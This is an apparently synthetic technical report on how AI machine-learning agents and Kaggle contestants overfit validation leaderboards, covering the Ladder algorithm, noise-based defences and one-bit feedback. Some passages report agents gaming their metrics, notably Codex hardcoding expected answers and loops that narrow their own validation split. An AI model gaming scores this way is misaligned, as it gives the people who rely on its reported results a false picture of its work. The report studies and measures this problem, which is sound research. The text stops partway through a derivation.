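# Validation Leaderboards for AI Agents and Overfitting Before the Held-Out Test

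## The data sets, the leaderboard and the ways a validation score can mislead

An AI agent for machine learning is a language model that builds other models. It reads a task description, writes training code, checks the result and tries again, often unattended for hours. The language model cannot run anything itself, so the software around it, called the harness, executes the code, passes back error messages, accepts finished models and returns their scores. Many authors call this software a scaffold, but this report uses "scaffold" only in its chemical sense, for the ring systems and linkers at the core of a molecule. A well-known public example of an agent is autoresearch, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, left it running overnight and reported 37 experiments and a 19% performance gain, according to Fortune (2026).

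Whether a gain like that is real depends on which data produced the score, and on how many times the agent consulted them.

### The loop and the three data sets

The organisers of a task divide the labelled data into three parts. The agent may inspect the training set freely and fit its models on it. The validation set supplies the scores that guide development, and the held-out test set plays no part until the end. For a task on census data, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses 150,000 examples for training, 50,000 for validation and 50,000 for the final test. Its harness keeps the validation examples out of the agent's workspace, and the agent can use them only through an evaluation program that returns a number. In the tasks that *MARS* (2026) covers, by contrast, the agent must split its own validation set from the development data if the organisers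 have not supplied one, and it then has the validation answers as well.

A validation leaderboard is any channel that returns validation scores or ranks during development. Kaggle, the competition site, calls its version the public leaderboard. For an agent working alone, it may be just a line in a log file.

In each round of the loop, the agent proposes a change, trains a model, submits it, sees the validation score and revises. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) told their agents to test one idea per experiment, save the code before measuring it, keep the change only if the score improved and otherwise restore the previous version. Their agents stop when the budget runs out or after about 15 experiments without improvement. When a loop like this ends, the agent or the harness chooses one model, usually the one with the best validation score,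 and someone scores it once on the held-out test set.

The agent chooses its next model based on earlier scores on the same examples, and it may do so hundreds of times. This adaptive reuse is the one way the loop departs from the textbook method, in which a cautious analyst fixes a list of models and scores each of them once.

### Three faults under one name

People tend to say an agent "overfitted" whenever its high validation score fails to hold up, which makes the word too broad. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a research agent of that name, traces the gap between validation and test scores to agents gaming metrics they report themselves, repeated use of one validation set, software bugs and lucky random splits. It helps to separate three faults, because fixing one may not fix the others.

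**Choosing a lucky model among many.** Every validation score depends partly on luck, since a model may happen to suit the particular examples in the set. The model at the top of a long list is usually there partly for that reason. This can happen even when nobody cheats and the agent never sees the answers.

**Using the validation answers directly.** Askarbekuly and colleagues had two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, write programs to identify which verses of the Quran appear in a speech-recognition transcript. Programs were scored by their error, so lower was better, and reports on failed cases included the expected answer. Codex reached a mean error of 0.007 against Claude's 0.078, largely by hardcoding answers to individual recordings. Its programs contained between 19 and 41 hardcoded verse numbers per run, while Claude's contained none. In a second study, the researchers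 withheld the expected answers, added a held-out test set, told the agents about it and isolated the runs from one another. The hardcoding disappeared, but Codex still did better at finding and separating the verses in the held-out recordings, with an error of 0.085 against Claude's 0.121, so it had also developed a good general method. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, the experiment cannot show which of them stopped the hardcoding.

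An agent that controls its own validation set has more ways to raise its score. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) mentions loops that do this by changing random seeds or narrowing the validation split. Trying new seeds until the score goes up is another case of the lucky-model fault, while narrowing the split changes the data used to score the model.

**Putting related items on both sides of a split.** Suppose a hospital has ten scans from each of 100 patients, and someone randomly divides the 1,000 scans into training, validation and test sets. Almost every patient in the validation set will then have other scans in the training set. A model can score well by recognising the patient, which will not help with new patients. This is a form of leakage, in which a model gets information about the answers that it will not have in use. Choosing among fewer models does not fix the problem,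 and neither does scoring on the test set only once, because the test set has the same defect. A group split fixes it by keeping all of a patient's scans in the same set.

The lucky model and the memorised answers both cause validation overfitting in the strict sense, which is a gain in validation score that does not carry over to new data from the same source. Related items can cause a gain that carries over fully to the test set but disappears in the clinic.

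### The best of a hundred equal models

The size of the luck is easy to calculate in a simple case. Take 100 models, each of which would answer exactly 80% of an endless supply of new examples correctly, and score them all on the same 1,000 validation examples. The standard error of one score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126,

or 1.26 percentage points. Most of the scores will therefore fall between about 78.7% and 81.3%. The leader will not. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and 2.51 × 1.26 is about 3.2. The leaderboard shows a best model at roughly 83.2%, and on new data that model gets 80%.

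With 10,000 validation examples the standard error falls to 0.4 points and the expected excess to about 1.0. The same calculation for other numbers of models gives:

| Equal models scored | Expected excess of the best score, 1,000 examples | Expected excess, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

Most of the inflation in the best validation score comes from the first few models compared. Going from one model to 16 adds more than two points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than one. A common approximation for the multiplier, √(2 ln K) for K models, is too high at these sizes. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that it gives 1.67 for four models, when the correct value is 1.03.

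The calculation assumes that models err independently, but real models often fail on the same examples. When two models do, a validation set that happens to contain many easy examples raises both scores equally and gives neither an advantage. Luck can put one model ahead only through examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this overlap for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas independent errors would have given 62%.

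At 80% accuracy, independent errors would produce agreement of 68%. If the 100 models in the example agreed 85% of the time instead, the expected lead of the best score over the average one would drop from 3.2 points to about 2.2. It would be about 1.3 at 95% agreement, and zero if all the models made identical predictions. An agent that makes small edits to one training script probably produces models that agree often. Mania and colleagues also found high agreement among models from automated searches over settings and architectures, which supports that guess but does not settle it for language-model agents. Luck that all the models share can still make every score on the board too high or too low together, but it does not grow as the agent submits more models.

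Models also differ in real quality, and then selection does some good. Hu and Tang give a formula for the expected overstatement:

(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the multiplier, 2.51 for 100 models. With no real differences, h² is zero and the result is again 3.2 points. If the true accuracies instead vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 1.26 points, the same as the noise, the best score will be about 84.5% and the model behind it will have a true accuracy of about 82.2%. Picking that model is still the right decision, but about half of its 4.5-point advantage over the average is luck.

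### What happens in actual loops

Hu and Tang also measured the effect. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and keep the best one if it beat the current version on a small, reused set of items. They then compared the final score on that set with accuracy on 600 separate items. The score was 13 to 20 points too high when the reused set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting, so most of the selection was among changes that did harm. A rewrite that wins by luck may also block later candidates, which have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and their data are consistent with it, but they did not isolate it as a cause.

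In a similar case from chemistry, *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports an agent loop whose changes to the model raised the aggregate validation score on one suite of tasks by 0.041. The gain was only 0.003 on a test scored once. Picking the highest validation score from many trials would produce this pattern. Such loops can still find real improvements, since a pipeline combining the best validated change for each task kept positive test gains on all three suites in the study.

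A validation score can mislead even when an agent never revises its work. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), the researchers had a language model write many programs, each in a single attempt, and picked the one that scored best on a small proxy task. For one of the two pools of programs, the pick did worse on the full benchmark as the pool grew, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a defective program that the proxy rated highly. The proxy used synthetic data and the benchmark used genomic data, so the drop was not due to sampling luck alone.

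Adaptive reuse can in principle increase the error further. For a list of k models fixed in advance, the largest error on n examples grows roughly as √(log k / n). Mania and colleagues note that a simple adaptive strategy can push it to √(k / n). Moving from 100 models to 10,000 multiplies the first by 1.4 and the second by 10. Reaching that worst case requires combining models according to their earlier scores. The Ladder leaderboard algorithm is designed to withstand such strategies.

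The clearest example is a single run in *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language models on long research tasks. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to choose up to 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000. A fixed recipe then fine-tuned a small language model on them. The goal was a high score on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts that checks whether a model follows precise instructions. The agent measured its early attempts on 50 samples. In the second round, the fine-tuned model scored 0.52, against 0.48 without fine-tuning.

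On 50 samples, that difference is two answers. The standard error was 0.07, and a model with a true accuracy of 0.4732 would score 0.52 or better on 50 random prompts about three times in ten. The agent nevertheless spent rounds three to eight, each with more than 20 minutes of training, trying to repeat or beat that score. Then it switched to all 541 prompts, where the standard error was 0.021. The untouched model scored 0.4732, and the agent's best recipe, a single training step on eight examples, only matched it.

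This account comes from the agent's notes on its own run. The agent also reported that a fault in the evaluation program had returned some stale scores in the early rounds, so luck may not explain the whole episode. Even without the fault, the arithmetic was reason enough to distrust the 0.52. Li and colleagues print the agent's later advice to use the small sample for quick filtering and base any serious decision on the full set.

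### The self-selected result and the oracle result

An inflated score is a nuisance. A wrong choice costs actual accuracy, and measuring that cost takes a different comparison. Suppose an agent submits three models in this order:

| Model | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| B | 83.0% | 79.8% |
| C | 82.0% | 81.4% |

The agent sees only the validation column and chooses B. Its self-selected result is B's test score, 79.8%. The oracle result is the highest test score among all the submissions, 81.4%, which only someone with the test labels could have identified. The selection gap is the oracle result minus the self-selected result, here 1.6 points. This gap is separate from B's drop from 83.0% on validation to 79.8% on test. If all three validation scores had been five points higher, that drop would be larger and the selection gap would be unchanged.

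In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) study hyperparameter tuning, the automated search for settings such as a learning rate. They call the selection gap "test regret" and the difference between validation and test "meta-overfitting". They use "overtuning" more narrowly, for the loss relative to the best model that ever held first place. In the example, A led until B arrived and C never led, so the overtuning is 0.7 points. They reanalysed large collections of past tuning runs and found no overtuning in about 60% of the runs. In roughly 10%, the search ended with a configuration worse than the default or the first one tried.

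The selection gap can also mislead, because the oracle picks its winner from noisy scores too. In the earlier example of 100 equal models with independent errors, a test set of 1,000 examples would give an average self-selected result of 80% and an oracle result of about 83.2%. The gap would be about 3.2 points even though no model is better than the others. Readers need to know how large a gap luck alone would produce before they treat a selection gap as accuracy that a better choice would have recovered.

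## Kaggle-style competitions and the Ladder algorithm

People worked in this loop for years before agents did. On Kaggle, hundreds or thousands of teams compete on the same prediction problem. In the mid-2010s, theorists proved that a contestant can use the loop to push a validation score far above the model's true performance, and they designed leaderboards that resist this. Researchers who later examined the records of real competitions found that such inflation had been rare.

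### Public and private leaderboards

Kaggle gives contestants a labelled training set and an unlabelled set that shuffles together a validation part and a held-out test part. Contestants submit predictions for the whole unlabelled set and are not supposed to know which examples belong to which part. The server scores both parts but shows only the validation score while the competition runs. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains that the public leaderboard lists each contestant's best validation score. The test scores make up the private leaderboard, which Kaggle reveals at the end and uses to pick the winners.

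A team's rank can differ between the public and private leaderboards. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle challenge on Higgs boson data with close to 2,000 participants. Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its score, and its public results show a sharp peak that does not appear in its private results. The top ten teams had similar scores, so a slightly lower score could move a team down several places.

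### Why the usual confidence interval fails

There is a standard guarantee for a list of k models that someone fixes before seeing any scores. With n validation examples, the chance that any of the k measured error rates is off by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

With 4,000 examples, this gives a margin of 2.1 percentage points at 95% confidence for one model and only 3.6 points for 1,000 models.

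The proof assumes that the models are independent of the validation examples. A contestant who revises a model after seeing its score breaks that assumption, because the score depends on the hidden labels and the next model depends on the score. Mania and colleagues repair the proof by counting every model that the contestant might have submitted after every possible sequence of scores. An accuracy on n examples can take n + 1 values, so a contestant who follows a fixed strategy for k rounds could end up submitting any of (n + 1)^(k − 1) models. With that number in place of k, the margin for 1,000 rounds on 4,000 examples is more than 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing.

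The field that studies this problem is called adaptive data analysis, and its founding paper is *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014). Scores can still be accurate when the guarantee is empty, so someone had to produce a strategy that makes them wrong to show that this can happen.

### Climbing the leaderboard with random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that works without looking at the data at all. Their example has two classes and 12,000 hidden labels, of which 4,000 feed the public leaderboard. The attacker does the following:

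1. Write k submissions by flipping a coin for every label.
2. Submit each one and note its public score.
3. Throw away every submission that scored below 50%.
4. For each label, take a majority vote among the submissions that remain, and submit the result.

A coin-flip submission gets 50% of the 4,000 public labels right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points. The submissions that survive step 3 average about 50.6%, so each has a probability of about 0.506 of being right on any one public label. Because their errors are independent, a majority vote among hundreds of them is right on the public labels much more often than any single submission. The other 8,000 labels had no influence on which submissions survived, so the vote on those labels is still a coin flip.

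The expected scores for this set-up follow from a short calculation:

| Random submissions | Best single one, public score | Majority vote, public score | Majority vote, other 8,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 52.7% | 65.5% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 50% |

The second column shows the lucky-model effect alone, and the third shows what adaptive reuse can add. The third column's excess over 50% grows roughly as √(k/n) until it nears the ceiling.

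A bad submission is as informative as a good one, since an attacker can reverse all its answers. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, used this version of the attack on 1,000 labels to raise the public score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. Rounding the scores does not help much. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when the displayed scores are off by up to 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle at the time rounded to the fifth decimal place, which introduces a much smaller error.

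Few contestants would submit random guesses, but many average several of their models and choose which ones to include by public score. Mania and colleagues point out that the attack resembles this practice.

### How the Ladder works

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder algorithm, gives contestants less feedback. It stores the best error rate displayed so far for each contestant and uses a fixed step size η. The algorithm measures each new submission's error on the validation set. If that error is lower than the contestant's displayed best by more than η, the algorithm rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and displays it. Otherwise it displays the old number again.

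With a step size of 0.01, four submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Measured error | Error needed for an update | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.237 | any | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.232 | below 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.226 | below 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.224 | below 0.22 | 0.23 |

The contestant learns only that the second and fourth submissions were not clear improvements. So the contestant cannot sort random submissions into slightly good and slightly bad ones, as the majority vote requires.

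The Ladder gives up on scoring every model accurately. There was good reason to, since Blum and Hardt cite proofs that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can do that for more than about n² adaptively chosen models. They ask only that the board be right about the best model so far. After each round, take the difference between the displayed error and the lowest true error among all the models submitted up to then. The leaderboard error is the largest such difference over the whole competition:

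leaderboard error = max over rounds t of | min(true errors of models 1 to t) − displayed error at t |.

The Ladder keeps this quantity, with high probability, below a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions k appears only inside the logarithm, so the bound grows slowly as a contestant submits more models. As before, the proof counts every model that the contestant might have submitted, but the count is now much smaller. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, and every update lowers the displayed one by roughly η or more, so the display can change only about 1/η times. A list of when those changes came and what they were would record everything the contestant has learned from the leaderboard. A larger η means fewer changes but a coarser score, and the two effects balance when η is around n^(−1/3). No leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even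 when contestants fix all their models in advance.

An organiser may not know which step size will suit a competition, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin from the data. It compares the new submission with the previous best example by example, takes the standard deviation s of the differences in loss, and requires an improvement of s/√n. This is roughly a one-sided significance test at the 0.15 level. They call it a heuristic because the test's assumptions fail when contestants adapt their submissions to earlier scores.

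They first tested this version against the attack, with the attacker keeping every random submission that improved the displayed score, which is the more effective choice against a Ladder. The error in the final score was no larger than luck among k random submissions would explain. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 3,600 public and 8,400 private examples. The Ladder's rankings were nearly identical to Kaggle's, and among the top ten on the private board, only the sixth and eighth places differed. This second test shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition, but it could not show a benefit because that contest had hardly any overfitting to prevent.

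### Adding noise

The Ladder displays a nearly exact score whenever it updates. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) proves that any algorithm that does this has a leaderboard error of at least order n^(−1/3), so a better rate requires a less exact display. Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds random noise to both the comparison and the released score, and its error shrinks as n^(−0.4). For 10,000 validation examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give errors of 4.6 and 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the ideal n^(−1/2). Hardt also shows that any further improvement would solve part of a harder open problem, answering arbitrary adaptive questions about a data set.

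The proof suggests a stronger attack. Random submissions to the ordinary Ladder soon stop producing updates, because new ones rarely beat the record. But a contestant who knows the answers to some easy examples can get a few more of those right each time, so that the total keeps improving and the updates continue, while testing random guesses on the rest. Hardt simulated the majority vote that this would allow and found that adding noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the attack. With a few thousand examples, noise of that size also shifts an honest contestant's score by a few percentage points.

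An earlier method, the reusable holdout, already relied mainly on noise. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the validation set. The analyst has the training set and may ask for the average of any quantity, such as a model's error. Thresholdout computes that average on both sets. If the two values agree to within a noisy threshold, it returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing new about the validation set. If they disagree, it returns the validation value with noise added and counts the query against a fixed limit. Once the analyst reaches the limit, Thresholdout stops answering. According to Mania and colleagues, noise-based methods like this one allow quadratically more adaptive questions in the worst case than returning exact scores does.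 Thresholdout can answer a wider range of questions than the Ladder, but it will eventually stop answering an analyst who keeps overfitting the training set.

### Extra accounts and small validation sets

The Ladder's guarantee covers one contestant with one account. Zheng extended it to a contestant with M accounts, and the error bound becomes a constant times

(M log k / n)^(1/3).

To keep the error within ε, an organiser needs on the order of M log k / ε³ examples, where M is the number of accounts and k is the number of submissions. Ten times as many accounts therefore require ten times as much data. A contestant who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, so the Ladder gives no protection. Zheng estimates, leaving out constants and logarithms, that with one account, keeping the error within 0.1 takes 1,000 examples and keeping it within 0.01 takes a million. Zheng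 doubts that most organisers could spare a million labelled examples, and suggests that those who could might do better to give them to contestants for training. The bound may be too pessimistic, though, since Zheng knew of no attack that reaches it.

Zheng also found an attack on the version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The attacker submits half 1s and half 0s, then swaps a single 1 with a single 0 in each new submission. Because consecutive submissions differ in only two labels, s is very small, and the required improvement falls to about 1.4/n. A swap that gets both labels right improves the score by 2/n, so the Ladder reports an improvement for every correct swap, and the attacker can repeat this to recover more labels.

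The Ladder can also be overfit when the validation set is small. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) addresses biomedical contests, where data may be available for only a few hundred patients. One of its simulations had 120 samples, divided about equally between training, public and final sets, and 1,000 features, none of them related to the outcome. The attacker submits one model per feature and keeps the feature that caused the last change in the displayed score, then tries adding each of the others and repeats the process. After ten passes, the Ladder displayed a mean squared error of about 0.4, while the expected error on the final set was close to 1, no better than always guessing the average.

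Ten passes take nearly 10,000 submissions, so a limit of a few submissions a day would also stop this attack. Chaibub Neto and colleagues wanted to relax such limits, which keep honest contestants from improving their models. Their fix, LadderBoot, resamples the validation examples at random with replacement, computes the score on each resample and displays the average. In the simulation, averaging over 10 resamples added enough noise to hide the jumps, but averaging over 100 or 1,000 did not. An attacker can still average out the noise by submitting the same model many times, so organisers have to reject duplicate submissions or keep some limit.

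### Little overfitting in 120 competitions

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) measured how much contestants overfit the validation set when they are simply trying to win. It compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests from Kaggle's public records, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Contestants see no private scores until the end, so public scores that are systematically better than private ones are a sign of adaptation to the validation set.

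"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" focuses on 34 Kaggle contests scored by accuracy. Submissions had nearly the same public and private accuracy in all but one contest, where the organisers had not split the data at random. In most contests, the average gap across all submissions was within 2 percentage points, and it was positive about as often as negative.

Five contests had larger gaps, but Roelofs and colleagues do not count any of them as adaptive overfitting. One is the contest with the faulty split. Another used brain recordings from only seven people, and the organisers did not split those randomly either, according to the paper's appendix. The other three each had a public or private set of 90 to 209 examples. From the overall pattern, they suggest about 10,000 examples, public and private together, as a reasonable minimum.

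They did find signs of overfitting when they looked harder. Among the top tenth of submissions to a contest run by the insurer Allstate, public accuracy exceeded private accuracy by about one point. The public set had 59,657 examples and accuracies were near 55%, so the standard error of a public score was 0.2 points. Selecting the top tenth by that score would produce an average gap of at most 0.4 points by chance. The rest of the gap may come from adaptation to the public set, or the public examples may have been slightly easier for every model.

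Roelofs and colleagues also calculated, for each submission, how often randomly dividing its mistakes would produce a gap as large as the observed one. In the four largest accuracy contests, improbably large gaps were most common in the top tenth and least common among teams' first submissions, which is the pattern adaptation would produce. But the test treats submissions as independent when many come from the same software libraries, and with 200,000 examples it detects differences too small to matter.

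They conclude that substantial overfitting is unlikely in ordinary work, and they question whether limits on reusing a validation set make results more reliable. The data support the first conclusion well for contests like these but can't support the second, because Kaggle restricted how often contestants could submit. Although the photo contest drew 1,785 submissions, that was only about nine per team, too few for the majority vote to achieve much. Contestants also knew that private scores would decide the prizes, so they had good reason not to trust the public board.

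### New test sets for old benchmarks

The standard image recognition benchmarks had no such limits. Researchers tuned their models against the same published images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for about ten years, in effect turning them into validation sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each benchmark by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection. For ImageNet, they gathered candidate images from Flickr from a similar period, hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions, and kept 10,000 images. They ran a wide range of published models on both new test sets.

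Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet:

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
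| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

A decade of overfitting does not seem to explain these drops in accuracy. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old images, so overfitting should have made their drops larger, but their drops were smaller. Each point gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of 1.69 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 points for ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed.

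Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply harder, and for ImageNet they have direct evidence. They made three correctly labeled versions of the new set from the same pool, varying the share of workers who had picked each image as a correct example of its class. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version meant to match the old images, 3.2 points lower on a stricter version, and 2.1 points higher on the images that workers picked most often.

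Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, that the matching was slightly biased. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so an image could match the old ones by luck even if its true pick rate was lower. After they remeasured the rates and corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

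Overfitting could still explain part of the remaining drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues note that their data cannot exclude a form of it that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount. The slopes don't settle the question either, because a harder test set leaves good models more errors to remove, which could mask a small loss from overfitting. The experiment does rule out the possibility that progress on the old images was mostly an illusion.

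### Why people overfitted so little

One explanation is that people's models resemble each other. Mania and colleagues found high agreement among ImageNet classifiers, which means that a validation set can be used to evaluate many more models than the standard bound suggests. For 50,000 images and models fixed in advance, a careful version of the standard calculation allows about 257,000 models before the chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Accounting for the measured agreement between pairs of models raises that number about fourfold. It reaches about 100 million under the further assumption that some images are easy for every model and that errors on the others are independent. That assumption does not hold exactly, and even a large limit is less generous than it seems, because an adaptive analyst has to count all the models they might have tried.

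*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, by Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), offers a second reason. A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is almost always wrong, so random submissions all get nearly the same score. On 4,000 examples, the standard deviation of their scores is 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.79 for two classes, so each score gives an attacker much less information. But the theory assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the labels. An attacker with a good model can often narrow an image down to a few likely classes, which removes much of this handicap. The number of classes also cannot explain the Kaggle results in general, because some of those contests, such as one on telling dogs from cats, had only two.

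Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it. If they check only whether a new model clearly beats the best one so far, and forget the exact scores of those that don't, they learn about as much as they would from the algorithm. Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour this explanation over the idea that the usual methods produce only a limited variety of models, and several explanations may hold at once. A contestant who instead keeps every score and uses the small differences between them is not protected from overfitting in this way. A later version of the Ladder for AI agents does not depend on researchers' habits, because it returns only a single bit.

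## Agents given one-bit feedback, full scores or the validation data itself

The one-bit Ladder comes from Bertran and colleagues, who wanted to know how much an AI agent has to learn about the validation set to do well. Some of their agents learned only whether each new model beat the previous best, while others saw exact scores. One bit was enough to find good models, and neither group overfitted noticeably. In a separate stress test, agents that could read the validation examples and their answers, and were told to maximise the score, overfitted heavily.

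### Eight tasks and a neutral instruction

The experiment covers eight tasks from different areas of machine learning:

| Data set | Task | Training set | Validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predict from census records whether income exceeds $50,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Gene-Expr | Classify synthetic gene-expression profiles | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| SST-2 | Decide whether a sentence is positive or negative | 67,000 | 20,000 |
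| CIFAR-10 | Sort small photographs into 10 classes | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| ImageNet | Sort photographs into 1,000 classes | 1.28 million | 25,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Train an image generator | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| HH-RLHF | Predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred | 160,000 | 5,000 |
| WikiText-103 | Predict text | 100 million tokens | 5 million tokens |

A token is a word or part of a word. Each task also has a held-out test set as large as its validation set.

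Every agent was Claude Opus, running in Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent that searched, called the explorer, had to complete at least 15 rounds of the loop and could continue for several hundred. It was given neutral instructions to try a range of approaches and choose among them using the metric.

Each new best validation score counted as a checkpoint. The explorers given exact scores reached 41 checkpoints across the eight tasks, and their validation and held-out scores stayed close throughout.

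### Passing on a model in 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues suspected that agents overfit so little because good machine-learning strategies are short. A winning model is often a list of familiar choices, such as an architecture, an optimiser and a learning rate, and a list like that has little room for the quirks of particular validation examples. They tested the idea with a procedure they call output compression:

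1. A second agent reads the explorer's logs, scores and best training script, and writes a description of at most 32 or 64 tokens. The harness cuts off anything longer.
2. Other agents check the description for gaps and ambiguities, in up to four rounds.
3. A fresh agent, the reproducer, receives the description, the training set and some starter code. It never sees the validation set or the explorer's code, and its instructions forbid it to search for better settings.
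4. The harness scores the reproducer's model on the validation set and compares the result with the explorer's.

For SST-2, a 64-token description contained the name of a small pretrained language model, a few optimiser settings and an instruction for the reproducer to train until time ran out. For WikiText-103, the second agent had to invent a dense shorthand to fit a custom design into its description.

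At 32 tokens, the reproducer matched the explorer to within 5%, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 checkpoints. The count was the same at 64 tokens. Two of the three misses were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10, where the short description left out important details.

The 5% margin is generous because it is relative. If the explorer has 82% accuracy, a reproducer can score four points lower and still pass. To see how much the descriptions contributed, the researchers ran reproducers with a blank description on six of the tasks. These did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, which on the census task meant 79.2% on the held-out test set. The one-bit Ladder's final model for that task scored 81.9% on validation, and any score above 77.8% would be within 5% of that. A blank description would therefore probably have passed at every checkpoint on the census and SST-2 tasks, which account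 for eight of the 38 passes.

Other tasks give better evidence. On Gene-Expr, reproducers with a blank description averaged 61.8%, while the Ladder's final model reached 74.9%. A reproducer therefore needed information from its description to pass at the later checkpoints, and it passed at all four.

The researchers also shortened one WikiText-103 description step by step, from 64 tokens to 4, and gave each version to five fresh agents. The explorer's model had about 30 settings that differed from the defaults. Performance held up down to 16 tokens and dropped sharply at 8, when the description no longer had room for the batch size and two details of the architecture.

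### A Ladder that returns one bit

The one-bit Ladder limits what the explorer can learn, whereas output compression limits what it can pass on. After each submission, the harness compares the model's validation score with the best so far and returns "improved" or "not improved". The run ends after 50 submissions or seven improvements, whichever comes first.

The original Ladder shows a rounded score whenever a model beats the previous best by a minimum amount. This version never shows a score and has no minimum, so one more correct answer out of 5,000 counts as an improvement.

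On all eight tasks, agents with one-bit feedback did as well on the held-out test set as agents with exact scores, or slightly better. Each condition had only three runs per task, so the slight advantage may be chance. The more informative result is that the agents did no worse on any of these very different tasks. Bertran and colleagues suggest that agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, and that the differences in performance are large enough to show up in one-bit feedback.

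### Counting the possible transcripts

One-bit feedback also makes it possible to prove a limit on how far a validation score can be from the model's true performance. The proof works by counting every model the agent might have submitted, as in the Kaggle section.

If the training data and the agent's random seeds are fixed, the agent's submissions depend only on the answers it receives, so counting the possible sequences of answers is enough to bound the number of possible sequences of submissions.

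The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. To identify the model that made the j-th improvement, it is enough to know which of the other 49 submissions made the earlier improvements and the j-th itself. That is a choice of j − 1 positions out of 49, so the number of candidates is

N_j = C(49, j − 1).

With N_j models and n validation examples, the standard guarantee limits the chance that any score is off by more than ε to

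2N_j × exp(−2nε²).

To be right about all seven checkpoints with 95% confidence, allow each a failure probability of 0.05/7. Setting the expression above equal to that and solving for ε gives

ε_j = √( ln(280 × N_j) / 2n ),

where 280 is 2 divided by 0.05/7. With 5,000 validation examples, the first checkpoint has N₁ = 1. The logarithm is 5.63, and dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. The seventh has almost 14 million candidates, but their number counts only through its logarithm:

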